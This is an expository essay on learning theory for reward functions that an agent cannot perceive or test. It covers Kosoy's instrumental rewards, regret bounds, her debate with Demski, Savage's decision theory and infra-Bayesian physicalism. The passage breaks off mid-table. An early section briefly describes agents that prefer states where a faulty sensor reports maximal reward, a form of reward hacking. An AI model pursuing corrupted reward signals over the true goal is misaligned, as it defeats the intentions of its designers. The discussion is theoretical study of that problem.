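# Learnability and identifiability of reward functions that feedback never reveals

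## Rewards the agent sees, rewards it can test for, and rewards it can never detect

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, whether a person or a program, can learn by trial and error to reach a goal in an environment it does not fully know. The theory represents the goal as a reward, which is a number for each situation, and the agent should make the total over time large. In the textbook case, the agent sees this number after every action, but with many goals it does not. People donate to distant causes and never learn the results, and some care about things that no possible experience could give them evidence about.

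Identifiability and learnability are easy to confuse, but either can hold without the other. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine which function is the right one. A problem is learnable if an agent that starts without knowing the truth can eventually do nearly as well per round as an agent that knew it from the beginning.

### Agents, policies and regret

In each round of interaction with its environment, an agent takes an action, which may change the environment's state, and receives an observation. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state and observation, given the current state and action. The agent's policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history of actions and observations. If the observations show the state fully, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). If the agent gets only signals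 of the state, as a doctor sees symptoms of an infection, the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. A utility function is more general because it assigns a number to a whole outcome or history. Summed reward is the special case where that number is the sum of the rewards from each round. Sums over an endless future can grow without limit, so theorists often multiply the reward of round n by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1.

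A set of hypotheses represents the agent's uncertainty. Each hypothesis pairs one transition rule with one reward function, and the standard assumption is that one of the pairs is true. A prior assigns each hypothesis a probability before the agent sees any evidence.

Regret measures how much less reward a policy earns than an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the first round would earn. If hypothesis h is true, a policy's regret over T rounds is the expected total reward of the best policy for h minus the policy's own expected total reward. Worst-case regret is the policy's largest regret under any hypothesis. Bayesian regret is its average regret over all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so a policy's Bayesian regret is never above its worst-case regret, whatever the prior.

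### What the agent can find out about its reward

A pinball player sees the score change with every bounce of the ball. Most reinforcement learning theory covers this case, in which the agent perceives its reward. But the reward an agent sees can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* formalizes this problem for agents whose sensors or software report too much or too little reward. Such an agent may prefer a state in which a faulty sensor shows the maximum reward even though the true reward is small. The displayed reward is then only another observation, and the agent may or may not be able to learn the true reward.

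*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that do not see their reward as they earn it. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually does not see the result when it happens, and may never see it. Her reward is imperceptible but can still be tested, because an investigation into how the people in Africa are doing would give her an estimate of it, though this would take time or money. In the simplest version, which Kosoy cites from Krueger and colleagues (2016), the agent incurs a fixed penalty and learns the reward at once. In general, the test may take many rounds and may interfere with what the agent is trying to achieve.

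A reward can be imperceptible even when the agent sees the whole state. Kosoy describes a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. The robot sees every ball and every bin but does not know which metal is heavier, so it cannot tell whether an arrangement is good until it runs an experiment with a ball.

Now suppose that Alice cares about the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion, and that the world behaves in exactly the same way whether or not the monster exists and however it is faring. Her reward is now unobservable because no experiment she can perform gives any information about it. Whether a reward is unobservable depends on the actions and observations available to the agent, so a quantity that is unobservable for one agent may be observable for another.

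### Identifying a reward and learning to earn it

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give every possible history of observations the same probability, whatever the agent does. No experiment can distinguish them, so an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will always assign them the same relative odds as it did in its prior.

The reward function is identifiable within a set of hypotheses if no two hypotheses with different reward functions are observationally equivalent. Theorists often relax this strict requirement by stating which differences they will ignore. For instance, adding 5 to the reward of every state does not change how two policies compare if they run for the same number of rounds, so it may be enough to identify the reward function up to an additive constant.

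A set of hypotheses is learnable if there is a single policy whose average regret (regret divided by the number of rounds, T) tends to zero under every hypothesis in the set as T grows. Total regret may still increase, but more slowly than T. With discounting, the corresponding limit lets γ approach 1, and the policy may depend on γ. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) instead uses the "probably approximately correct" standard, which requires the learner to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. That standard applies to the policy that learning produces, while regret also includes the reward lost during learning.

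An agent can learn to act well without identifying its reward function. Suppose it has two actions and never receives any information about what they earn. Under one candidate reward function, the actions earn 1 and 0 per round; under the other, they earn 1 and 0.9. No amount of data can distinguish the two functions, but an agent that always takes the first action has zero regret under both. An agent must behave the same way under observationally equivalent hypotheses, so learnability requires a single policy that does nearly as well as possible under all of them.

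Irreversible actions cause the opposite failure. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per round forever, the other to a room that gives none, and the agent observes its reward. Going through either door identifies the reward function, but the agent can no longer change rooms. If it picks the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is (1−p)T if the left room gives the reward and pT if the right room does. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so average regret does not go to zero and the pair of hypotheses is not learnable. Such irreversible actions are called traps, and most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that there are none.

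### An example in which there is nothing to learn from

Ruling out traps is not enough once rewards can be hidden. Kosoy proves this with a POMDP that has three states: a starting state with reward 1/2, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent has two actions, here called "left" and "right", and it receives the same observation in every round, regardless of what has happened.

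The agent knows all of this, including the reward of each state, but it does not know which of two transition rules is true. Under the left rule, going left leads to the good state and going right leads to the bad one, from any state. Under the right rule, the actions have the opposite effects.

| | If the left rule is true | If the right rule is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going left | 1 | 0 |
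| Reward for going right | 0 | 1 |
| Observation after either action | lamp on | lamp on |

There are no traps, since a wrong action wastes only one round and the agent can correct it with the next action. But the two hypotheses require opposite behaviour, and they are observationally equivalent because a lamp that is always on is equally probable under both.

We count T rounds from the first action, leaving out the starting state because its reward is the same whatever happens. Let p be the expected fraction of rounds in which a policy goes left. This fraction is the same under both hypotheses because the policy gets no information about which one is true. A reference agent that knows the true rule receives a total reward of T. If the left rule is true, the policy's expected reward is pT and its regret is (1−p)T. If the right rule is true, these two values are swapped.

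The two regrets always add up to T. With a prior that gives each rule probability one half, Bayesian regret is therefore T/2 for every policy whatsoever: always left, always right, alternating, tossing a coin. Worst-case regret is the larger of pT and (1−p)T, which is never below T/2. It equals T/2 only when the agent goes left half the time, and it reaches T for an agent that commits itself to one side. Average regret is stuck at one half or more, and so the pair of hypotheses is not learnable. (These are the same losses as in the corridor with the locking doors, for the opposite reason. In the corridor the information comes one round too late, and here the agent could change course at any moment but never gets a reason to.)

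The problem is also unlearnable under the "probably approximately correct" standard. No single policy is less than half a unit per round from the optimum under both rules. The data are the same under both rules, so a learner that finds a nearly optimal policy nine times in ten when the left rule is true will do so at most one time in ten when the right rule is true.

A small amount of information would make this problem learnable. Suppose, in a variation that is not Kosoy's, that in each round the agent has a small chance ε of glimpsing the state it has just reached. After one glimpse, it knows enough to act optimally. Until then it can choose at random, at an expected loss of 1/2 per round, and the average wait is 1/ε rounds. Total expected regret is therefore at most 1/(2ε), however long the interaction lasts. If a glimpse comes every thousand rounds on average, the agent expects to lose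 at most 500 out of a possible million over a million rounds. The line between an imperceptible reward and an unobservable one is thus sharp in theory, since any ε above zero makes the problem learnable, but it is much less sharp in practice. Over only a hundred rounds, the same agent would still expect to lose nearly 48 units, compared with 50 if it could never get a glimpse.

### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of values

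In Kosoy's example, the agent knows the reward function exactly but lacks a fact about the world, namely which action leads to which state. Alice is certain that she wants the monster to be happy, but she does not know whether it prefers her to cook pasta or rice.

In the version about values, the agent knows that left always leads to state A and right always leads to state B. It does not know which of two reward functions is correct, one that assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, or one that does the reverse. Alice now knows exactly what each dish does to the monster, but not which of the resulting conditions is worth having. The table of rewards and all the regret figures are the same as before. Kosoy's general definition covers both versions because it allows the transition rule and the reward function to be unknown at the same time.

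The agreement arises because the states are, in Kosoy's phrase, "just abstract labels in a model". Swapping the names of the good and the bad state turns the hypothesis with the left rule into one with the right rule and the opposite reward function. Both hypotheses predict the same observations and the same reward for every action. As long as the two states look alike to the agent, a mistake about facts and a mistake about values are mathematically the same problem.

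Uncertainty about which action leads to which state differs from uncertainty about which state is valuable once the agent can observe its state. Suppose a lamp shines green in one state and red in the other. An agent that knows green is worth 1, but not which action leads there, finds out in the first round. If the agent instead doesn't know which colour is valuable, it cannot learn this by watching the lamp, however long it watches. Better sensors therefore resolve uncertainty about facts, but an agent that is unsure which states have value may observe everything in its surroundings and still face an unobservable reward, unless something there, such as a person who knows the answer, carries information about the reward function.

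### Replacing the hidden reward by its expected value

At any point, the agent can replace a hidden reward with its expected value given the actions and observations so far. This effective reward depends only on things the agent has access to, so it looks like an ordinary perceived reward. In Kosoy's example with an even prior, the effective reward is 1/2 in every round, whichever way the agent goes, because the good state and the bad state are always equally probable.

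Replacing the true reward with the effective reward does not change expected utility. The effective reward is a conditional expectation of the true reward, so averaging it over all possible histories gives the true reward's ordinary expectation. For any policy, the two rewards therefore have the same expected value in each round, and their expected sums are equal, with or without discounting. An agent that ranks its options by expected utility will rank them the same way using either reward.

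Replacing true reward with effective reward does not preserve regret. In the example, every policy, including the best one, earns an effective reward of exactly 1/2 per round, so regret falls from T/2 to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the starting state included, a reference agent that knows the transition rule earns 99.5 in true reward, while any agent that does not know it can expect 50, so the Bayesian regret is 49.5. In effective reward, both agents earn 50 and the regret is zero.

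The replacement changes the reference agent. Regret compares the learner with an agent that knows which hypothesis is true. After the replacement, as Kosoy points out, the reference agent still knows how the observations behave, but it computes its reward as if it did not know the true environment. In the example, the observations contain no useful information, so the reference agent is as ignorant as the learner. The environment itself has not changed, so if the right rule is true, an agent that always goes left still earns nothing in any round.

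The distortion also appears in problems that an agent can learn. If the interaction never ends in the variation where the agent glimpses the state every thousand rounds on average, the true expected regret is 500, nearly all of it from the long wait for the first glimpse. Measured in effective reward, the regret is 1/2. Until the first glimpse, the informed reference agent is credited with only 1/2 per round, although it actually receives 1, so the loss from waiting disappears from the calculation. Kosoy also raises a computational objection. The true reward may be a simple function of the state, but the effective reward depends on the entire history, and a general-purpose learning algorithm that ignores its special structure may be much less efficient because of the added complexity.

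Regret is no better than expected utility as a guide to action. The reference agent's rewards do not depend on what the learner does, so the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is always the policy with the highest expected utility. An agent that gives the left rule probability 0.9 should go left because it can expect 0.9 per round, even though no observation will ever confirm the choice and its worst-case regret is the full T. The two measures differ on whether the agent has a problem that learning could solve. The agent has a best choice by expected utility from the first round on, but measuring by regret adds a permanent loss that no learner can reduce.

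Theorists disagree about whether hypotheses like this pair belong in learning theory. Kosoy rules them out in advance by defining rewards through differences that some experiment could detect. Others hold that rational choice makes sense without this restriction, or that unlearnable problems are worth keeping because they mark the limits of what can be learned.

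## The case for leaving undetectable rewards out

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, starts her case for excluding undetectable rewards from what she wants that theory to do. She argues that people can only speculate about how an intelligent agent works inside, but they should be able to explain what one is by stating properties that a good agent would have. She usually chooses a regret bound, a guarantee that an agent's regret stays below some figure for a whole class of environments. If someone proves that a bound is impossible, no agent of any design can meet it.

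In the example of the lamp that is always on, average regret stays at one half or more whatever the agent does, so a better algorithm would not help. Kosoy attributes this to the reward function, which depends on a difference that no experiment could detect, as does Alice's concern for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Kosoy therefore changes what may count as a reward.

In September 2019, five months after her essay, Kosoy defended this choice in an exchange with Abram Demski, another theorist of rational agency. Demski had said that a complete lack of feedback about reward would be a dire situation for learning theory. Kosoy answered that her formalism already covers agents that get such feedback only sometimes and have to give something up to get it. The only other case she could see was a utility function that depends on something undetectable, like the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and she wrote,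 "I am not sure that's an interesting case to study." This was a tentative judgement about what deserves study, and she did not claim that such goals are incoherent. Demski replied that there is still a notion of rationality to study in such cases.

### States defined by what would follow

Kosoy replaces the state label with the instrumental state, a complete table of predictions. For one round, the table gives the probability of each observation after each action. For two rounds, it also gives the one-round table that would hold after each combination of action and observation. The full instrumental state extends this to infinitely many rounds and includes predictions for courses of action that the agent will never take.

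Kosoy proves that two instrumental states are the same if they give every history the same probability under every policy. Observationally equivalent states therefore merge into one. In the lamp example, the starting state, the good state and the bad state share a single table, in which the lamp is certain to be on after any sequence of actions. A reward function on instrumental states must give all three the same reward, so every policy has zero regret. The original problem can no longer be expressed with such a reward function, though it is no easier than before. Alice's concern for people in Africa can still be expressed, because an investigation would probably find different things depending on how they are doing.

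An instrumental reward function gives a number to each table of predictions. Any model of the world, with its own states and transition rule, determines a table, and therefore a reward, for each of its states. An agent can therefore keep its reward function when it switches from describing a village in terms of people to describing it in terms of molecules. Kosoy's definition avoids the difficulty of translating rewards from one model into another, which de Blanc studied in 2011 under the name "ontological crises".

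The difficulty arises again when a designer has to write the reward down. She will usually know what she wants only in terms of one particular model, and she must extend that to every possible table of predictions. Kosoy considers several ways to do this, including choosing the extension with the shortest description, but does not settle on one.

### Why the reward must respect lotteries

Merging equivalent states is not enough, because some functions of the predictions still depend on things that no experiment can detect. Kosoy mentions a one-round case with two actions and two observations, in which the instrumental states form a square. A box with two buttons illustrates this case. The agent may press one button, once, and that button either clicks or stays silent. The state is a pair (x, y), where x and y are the probabilities that the first and second buttons, respectively, would click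 if pressed.

Suppose somebody sets the box by tossing a fair coin. In one lottery, both buttons click on heads and neither clicks on tails. In another, one button clicks on heads and the other on tails. Either way, each button clicks with probability one half, so both lotteries correspond to the centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2), and the agent cannot tell them apart from a single press.

Another example is a reward of 1 if the two buttons behave alike and 0 if they differ. Its expected value is 1 under the first lottery and 0 under the second, so the agent again cares which lottery it faces, although it would observe exactly the same things under both.

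Kosoy excludes such cases by requiring the reward to be affine. For any instrumental states θ and θ′ and any probability p,

R(pθ + (1−p)θ′) = pR(θ) + (1−p)R(θ′).

She argues that no observation distinguishes a mixture of instrumental states from a lottery over them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a standard result about rational choice under risk, implies that an agent should value a lottery at its expected value. The agent must then value the mixture the same way, or its reward would again depend on unobservable parts of its model.

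For the box, affine rewards have the form c + ax + by, so each pair of opposite corners has the same total reward. The reward for matching buttons is not affine, because it totals 2 for one pair and 0 for the other. If the agent could press both buttons in turn while the settings stayed fixed, the longer table of predictions would separate the two lotteries and the reward would become admissible.

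Kosoy also requires the reward to be continuous, which limits how much it can depend on the distant future. A reward of 1 if a lamp burns forever and 0 if it ever goes out is not continuous. A lamp that fails after a billion rounds matches an everlasting one until then, but their rewards differ by 1, and delaying the failure further doesn't reduce the difference.

### Every admissible reward has an experiment

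Kosoy's second definition begins with experiments. A terminable policy can decide to stop, and in every environment it eventually does so with probability 1. The experimenter adds a scoring rule r, which assigns a bounded number to the record of actions and observations up to the stopping point. The expected score, as a function of the instrumental state in which the experiment begins, is a reward function.

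Kosoy's Theorem 1 shows that the two definitions agree. The expected score of any terminable experiment is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 equals the expected score of some terminable experiment with scores between −2 and 2. A single run may give a misleading score, but the score is an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The reward may be different afterward, since the experiment may change the state.

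The box with two buttons shows how to construct the experiment. Suppose the reward is 0.75x + 0.25y. The agent presses the first button with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, and scores 1 for a click and 0 for silence. Its expected score equals the reward.

A reward that depends on an endless future needs a further step. Because the reward is continuous, Kosoy can write it as a main part that depends on a limited number of rounds, plus a series of shrinking corrections that depend on rounds further and further ahead. The agent picks one of these parts at random, with probability proportional to its size, measures only that part and scales up the result. Every run ends, but there may be no upper limit on how long a run lasts.

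The experiment can also be destructive. Kosoy imagines Clippy, an agent that wants to make paperclips, with access to a closed black box. Levers on the outside control machinery that can shape scrap metal inside, and sounds from the box give incomplete hints about what is happening. Mice run around inside and disrupt things. Clippy can open a shutter and see the metal through a window, but it cannot control the machinery while the shutter is open, and opening it makes the machinery thrash and ruin the metal's shape.

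Clippy can test for the number of paperclips in the box, so that number can serve as an instrumental reward. But to produce paperclips and keep them, Clippy has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and rely on the sounds and on what it learned about the levers from earlier looks. Theorem 1 guarantees that a test exists, but not that an agent can use it without losing too much reward.

### What the agent loses by testing

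Kosoy's Theorem 2 addresses that question with a bound on Bayesian regret. It assumes that the agent sees the full state and knows how reward depends on the predictions, but does not know the transition rule. The robot with the gold and silver balls is in this position, because it does not know which metal a weighing would show to be heavier. In the theorem, two hypotheses with the same transition rule always have the same reward, so all uncertainty about reward comes from uncertainty about that rule, and none is purely about values.

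The algorithm is a version of posterior sampling. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one transition rule at random according to its current beliefs and behaves as if that rule were true. The episode lasts a random number of rounds, from 1 to 2M−1, with an average of M. The agent then carries out the reward experiment for the state it is in, updates its beliefs, and begins the next episode. Because the episode length is random, the agent sometimes carries out the experiment in states that it normally only passes through.

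As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the regret per round is at most

C · ∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))].

Here C is a fixed constant and t is the longest expected duration of the reward experiment in any state and environment. The span τ is the most total reward an agent could lose, under any hypothesis, by starting in the worst state instead of the best. The dimensions D₁ and D₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. D₂, for example, reflects how many states an agent may have to measure before the results determine the rewards of the others. The expression tends to zero as γ approaches 1, so the agent learns to do nearly as well per round as one that knew the transition rule from the start.

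It learns more slowly than an agent that sees its reward. A discount factor γ corresponds to a horizon of about N = 1/(1−γ) rounds. The bound shrinks like the cube root of (ln N)/N, whereas the corresponding bound for perceived rewards shrinks like the square root. The difference comes from having to choose how often to measure. Leaving out constants and logarithms, interludes every M rounds cost about 1/M per round, and the N/M measurements leave an error of about √(M/N). Over a million rounds:

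| Average rounds between interludes | Cost of interruptions per round | Cost of error about the reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

An interval of about 100 rounds, the cube root of a million, keeps both costs low.

The theorem assumes that the span τ is finite, which rules out traps such as the doors that lock behind the agent. A measurement may spoil the agent's work, as Clippy's shutter does, but the agent must be able to recover. The experiments must also have a bounded expected length, which Theorem 1 does not guarantee. Kosoy proves that such experiments exist if the influence of predictions n rounds ahead on the reward shrinks at least as fast as λⁿ, for some λ below 1.

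She also notes that the theorem covers only fully observed states, and she leaves the general POMDP for later work. She adds that the formula omits a second term, which vanishes faster but depends on how complicated the possible transition rules are. That term may matter in practice because a realistic model can have exponentially many states.

The best support for excluding undetectable rewards is Theorem 2, which shows that a useful class of hidden rewards remains learnable after the exclusion. The theorem does not show that every undetectable difference must be excluded. Two reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart do no harm if the same action is best under both, but Kosoy's definition excludes such pairs too.

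### Rewards that depend on the agent's past

Kosoy has another reason for keeping the class of rewards narrow. She considers what she calls semi-instrumental rewards, which may depend on the agent's history of actions and observations as well as on the current instrumental state. Keeping a promise is a goal of this kind, because it depends on what was said earlier as well as on how things stand now. By Theorem 1, each history still has an experiment that estimates the reward. But the agent has to remember the history, and if it forgets, it may never be able to estimate the reward again.

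Her objection is that these rewards can make any behaviour look rational. For example, a robot might repeatedly pick up a ball and drop it. If its reward is 1 whenever its latest action follows this routine and 0 otherwise, the routine earns the maximum in every round, in any environment. It is therefore Bayes-optimal for every prior, meaning that no other policy has higher expected utility. The same construction works for any policy that prescribes a definite action after each history. So knowing that the robot is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward gives no information about whether it is intelligent.

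An instrumental reward depends only on the state of the environment, so the robot is rewarded for what it brings about, not for performing particular actions. Kosoy thinks this is arguably a better model of goal-directed behaviour, though she writes only that being optimal for some instrumental reward "seems like a stronger condition". However, a constant reward is also instrumental and makes every policy optimal, so optimality is informative only if the reward makes some policies better than others.

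Rewards attached to arbitrary state labels are at least as permissive as semi-instrumental ones, because a model can always include a hidden label that records whether the agent's last action followed the routine and attach the reward to that label.

This argument does not depend on learnability. Theorem 2's regret bound holds even when the reward depends on the label of the current state as well as on the predictions, which makes the reward semi-instrumental in a limited way. A reader who cares only about learnability could accept the exclusion of the monster and still allow goals about the past. To prefer the narrower class, the reader must also think that a theory of agents should distinguish behaviour that pursues a goal from behaviour that does not.

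### What happens after the agent dies

People buy life insurance for the sake of events they will not be there to observe. Kosoy discusses a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. Assassins open fire, and the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. Blocking them may be the best policy even if it destroys the robot, provided the person gets a chance to escape.

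Instrumental rewards handle the robot's death badly. The formalism assumes an endless sequence of actions and observations, so death needs special treatment. The simplest is to add a blank observation that the agent never receives while it is alive and always receives afterwards. Every state in which the agent is dead then has the same table of predictions, and so must have the same reward. The robot cannot rank a death after which the person escapes above one after which the person is shot anyway. Once the robot is dead, the theory treats the person's survival the same way as the monster's happiness, even though any bystander could check whether the person survived.

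Kosoy also considers treating the dead agent as a ghost that still observes the real world but can no longer affect it. For example, an AI connected to a camera might come to expect the video to continue after its own shutdown. What happens after the shutdown would then matter to the agent, but she calls the idea very fragile and doubts that it would lead to reasonable behaviour.

Death is usually a trap as well, so Theorem 2 no longer applies. One response is to give up on learnability and require only that the agent be Bayes-optimal. Kosoy finds this too weak, since it guarantees nothing in any specific environment, and also too strong, since the computation is intractable. But it would allow unobservable rewards. A model could then contain many dead states that look the same but have different rewards, and the bodyguard's choice would make sense. She writes that this approach would leave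 "no learnability or regret analysis".

She prefers delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can consult an outside advisor and so avoid the traps the advisor knows about. She would require instrumental rewards only while the agent is alive and let the rewards of dead states be arbitrary. She would also require experiments that are known to be safe. She thought it plausible that one could prove learnability under assumptions like these, but left the proof for future work. If the advisor acted to shut the agent down, the agent would assist.

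Kosoy speculates that human self-sacrifice may work in a similar way, with society advising individuals on the value of a world in which they no longer exist. This would explain individuals who give their lives for others, but not humanity as a whole sacrificing itself, since no one would be left to give the advice. She finds that restriction consistent with intuition.

The proposal weakens the exclusion considerably. The agent cannot detect differences between dead states, but Kosoy allows rewards to depend on them as long as some other source of information can guide the agent. She still requires a reward to be connected to some evidence or advice, and the monster is connected to neither.

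### Goals about computations

Kosoy's later work no longer requires an agent to define its goals through its own observations. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which she describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning when the agent's hypotheses may not include the true environment. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions, without treating any as more likely than the others, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

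Kosoy and Alexander Appel apply this idea in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, where value belongs to the computations that the physical universe runs. A later article, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If nobody ever worked it out, no calculator ran it and nobody laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid, then nothing in the physical world would depend on the answer, and the universe would not be running that computation. A person's experience is a much larger computation of the same kind. The agent's losses depend on which computations are running and on their results, wherever they take place.

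The theory lets an agent prefer some histories of hidden states to others, which Kosoy and Appel list as a benefit. They represent the rule by which the hidden states change as a program, and add a rule for what the agent would observe in each state. A history counts as real if the agent's observations agree with it and the universe actually runs the program at every step. The bodyguard's problem also becomes easier to solve, because the person's life is a computation that can go on after the robot's own has stopped, so the robot can value it.

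Under the new theory, an agent can also care about the monster. Suppose that two physical hypotheses predict the same observations, but the universe runs the computations of a happy monster under only one of them. The agent can care which hypothesis is true, but its observations will never help it decide, so its behaviour will depend on its initial beliefs. The new theory makes it possible to state the goal but not to learn it, and Kosoy and Appel write that they have not yet proved improved regret bounds.

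The first version also had the odd consequence that running more computations can never make things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. In a comment on the article, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room or a green room. Having neither experience must be the worst outcome and having both must be the best, even if the agent would detest the red room. It follows that death is always the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and that the destruction of the whole universe is the worst outcome for any agent. Kosoy and Appel concede that humans seem to have preferences that violate this principle.

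The principle holds because, in Kosoy and Appel's formalism, an agent can be sure that a computation is running but never that one is not, since a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on it. Kosoy and Appel considered removing the principle by keeping only the possibilities in which as few computations as possible are running, so that a program counts as running only if something in the hypothesis requires it. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way.

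The 2025 article uses a construction like this to remove the principle, so a hypothesis can now include the claim that certain programs are not running. The drawback is that narrowing a belief about physics and mathematics can sometimes add new possibilities about which computations are running. Kosoy still thinks the old principle reflects something true about learning, namely that an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that it is not.

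According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the theory automatically solves the problem of unobserved rewards, because the agent's goals no longer centre on its observations. The problem here is how to make an AI care about people whether or not it is observing them, and being able to state the goal may be enough for that purpose. The article also calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the theory, which still lacks a definition of regret that such agents could keep low.

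Kosoy has since sketched one. She accepts that, because of traps, an agent cannot in general learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true. She proposes that the agent learn enough mathematics, by running computations, to plan well according to the prior it already has.

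## The case that rational choice does not need observable utility

In the essay that Kosoy was answering, Demski wrote that an agent with no feedback about utility can judge its hypotheses only by their predictions, and must infer what it can about utility. When he raised the problem of missing feedback in 2019, he was not defending goals like Alice's concern for the monster.

After Kosoy objected, he changed "dire situation for learning theory" to "dire situation for reinforcement learning", because he did not want to limit the scope of learning theory too early. He had been thinking of classic theories of rational choice, such as Leonard Savage's, which make no assumption about whether anyone observes utility. He did not claim that the case mattered much to their discussion.

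Demski also thought that he and Kosoy used regret differently. He saw Kosoy as having a fairly fixed notion of regret and looking for algorithms that keep it low, while he was still looking for a notion that would capture what he wanted to understand. Kosoy answered that she does both. The difference matters for the lamp that is always on. If a theory of agents has to provide a guarantee, a regret of T/2 ends the analysis, but a theory that only has to describe which choices fit together can still be developed further.

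### Savage's theory of choice

The theory that the statistician Savage published in 1954 has four ingredients. A state of nature settles everything the agent is unsure about, and a consequence is what the agent ends up with, described in every respect the agent cares about. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and a preference relation ranks the acts.

In Savage's own example, which *Context-Dependent Utilities* sets out as a table, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first is safer but leaves a saucer to wash. The cook can also throw the egg away unopened. The consequence is then a five-egg omelet, with or without the waste of a good egg, and the cook never learns whether the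 egg was good.

Savage's axioms require preferences to be consistent. The agent must be able to compare any two acts, and its comparisons must not run in a circle. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states must not affect which act it prefers. If it would rather win a prize on one event than on another, it must keep that order when the prize changes. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy the full list behaves as if it had a probability p for each state and a utility u for each consequence. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, states the result for a finite number of states: the agent ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly when

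Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)·u(g(s)),

where each sum runs over all the states. The theorem gives a single p, and a u that is fixed apart from its zero point and its unit.

No axiom mentions what the agent sees after it has acted. The agent ranks acts while it is still uncertain, and later observations matter only if they change its probabilities. Suppose Alice gives probability 0.8 to the monster preferring pasta and 0.2 to its preferring rice. If a happy monster has utility 1 and an unhappy one 0, cooking pasta has expected utility 0.8 and cooking rice 0.2. Nothing she observes will change these probabilities, so she should cook pasta every time.

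Savage's axioms do not determine whether 0.8 is a sensible starting probability. Someone who starts from 0.2 will cook rice for life and satisfy the axioms just as well. Savage's standard therefore excludes much less than a regret bound does, which is why it still applies when no regret bound is possible.

### Caring about what one does not see

A mother wearing a blindfold still cares about her children. If her utility depended only on her own actions and observations, a world where her children are safe and one where they are hurt would be equally good to her, as long as she never found out. Donors care about strangers they will never meet, and people write wills because they care what happens after they die.

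These cases support Demski's point to different degrees. The mother can take the blindfold off and the donor can pay for an investigation, so Kosoy's instrumental reward functions already cover both. The author of the will cannot check the outcome, but the heirs can. Someone who pays for a mass for the soul of a dead relative is closer to Alice's position, since no living person can find out whether it helped. The familiar cases show that people value things they don't perceive. Goals that nobody could test are rarer, but they seem to exist, and people spend money on them.

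Demski's own example was that some people may want beautiful things to exist whether or not anyone ever sees them. Kosoy found this goal ill-defined, because it leaves open what a "thing" is and what it means for one to exist. She did not object to the absence of an observer. She could imagine an agent that values wild nature, if wild nature is among its basic concepts, or one that prefers certain computations to have certain results.

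### Whether an undetectable goal means anything

A harsher critic than Kosoy could say that a goal has no meaning if no experience could be evidence about whether it has been reached. Suppose Alice and Bob bet 100 dollars on which dish the monster prefers. Neither can ever collect, so it is hard to say what they have agreed to.

This is awkward for Savage's theory, which infers an agent's probabilities from its preferences between bets. His acts include every possible assignment of consequences to states, such as "100 dollars if the monster prefers pasta, nothing if it prefers rice". Alice can say how she would rank that act, but nobody can offer it to her. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, in *States and Eventualities*, argue that a Savage state is really an "eventuality", which the theory tacitly assumes is independent of how anyone observes the agent's preferences. They take this as a sign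 that observed choices can define and measure beliefs only within limits.

The critic still has to explain how people with undetectable goals behave. Suppose Bob has the same evidence and probabilities as Alice but wants the monster to be miserable. Alice then cooks pasta and Bob cooks rice. If a happy monster is worth 10 dollars to Alice, she will pay up to 6 dollars more for pasta than for rice, because pasta raises the probability of a happy monster from 0.2 to 0.8. Knowing their goals therefore helps predict what they buy, even though no one can observe whether the monster is happy.

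This reply shows that an undetectable goal can be a real feature of an agent, but not that there is any fact about the monster. The agent's goal also remains hard to infer from behavior. Bob would cook the same meal if he wished the monster well and thought that it probably preferred rice. Alice's 6 dollars would also make sense if she gave pasta a probability of only 0.6 but valued a happy monster at 30 dollars.

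### Probabilities that choices cannot fix

Decision theorists know a more general version of this difficulty as the problem of state-dependent utility. In Savage's formula, the utility of a consequence is the same in every state. Suppose instead that it may vary, so that u(s,c) is the utility of consequence c in state s. The expected utility of act f is then the sum of p(s)·u(s,f(s)). Now take any other probability p′ that is positive in every state, and define

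u′(s,c) = p(s)·u(s,c) / p′(s).

The product of probability and utility stays the same in every state, so every act keeps its expected utility and the ranking of acts does not change. Here are two descriptions of Alice, with the utility of an unhappy monster at 0 throughout:

| | Monster prefers pasta | Monster prefers rice |
|---|---|---|
| First description: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First description: utility of a happy monster | 1 | 1 |
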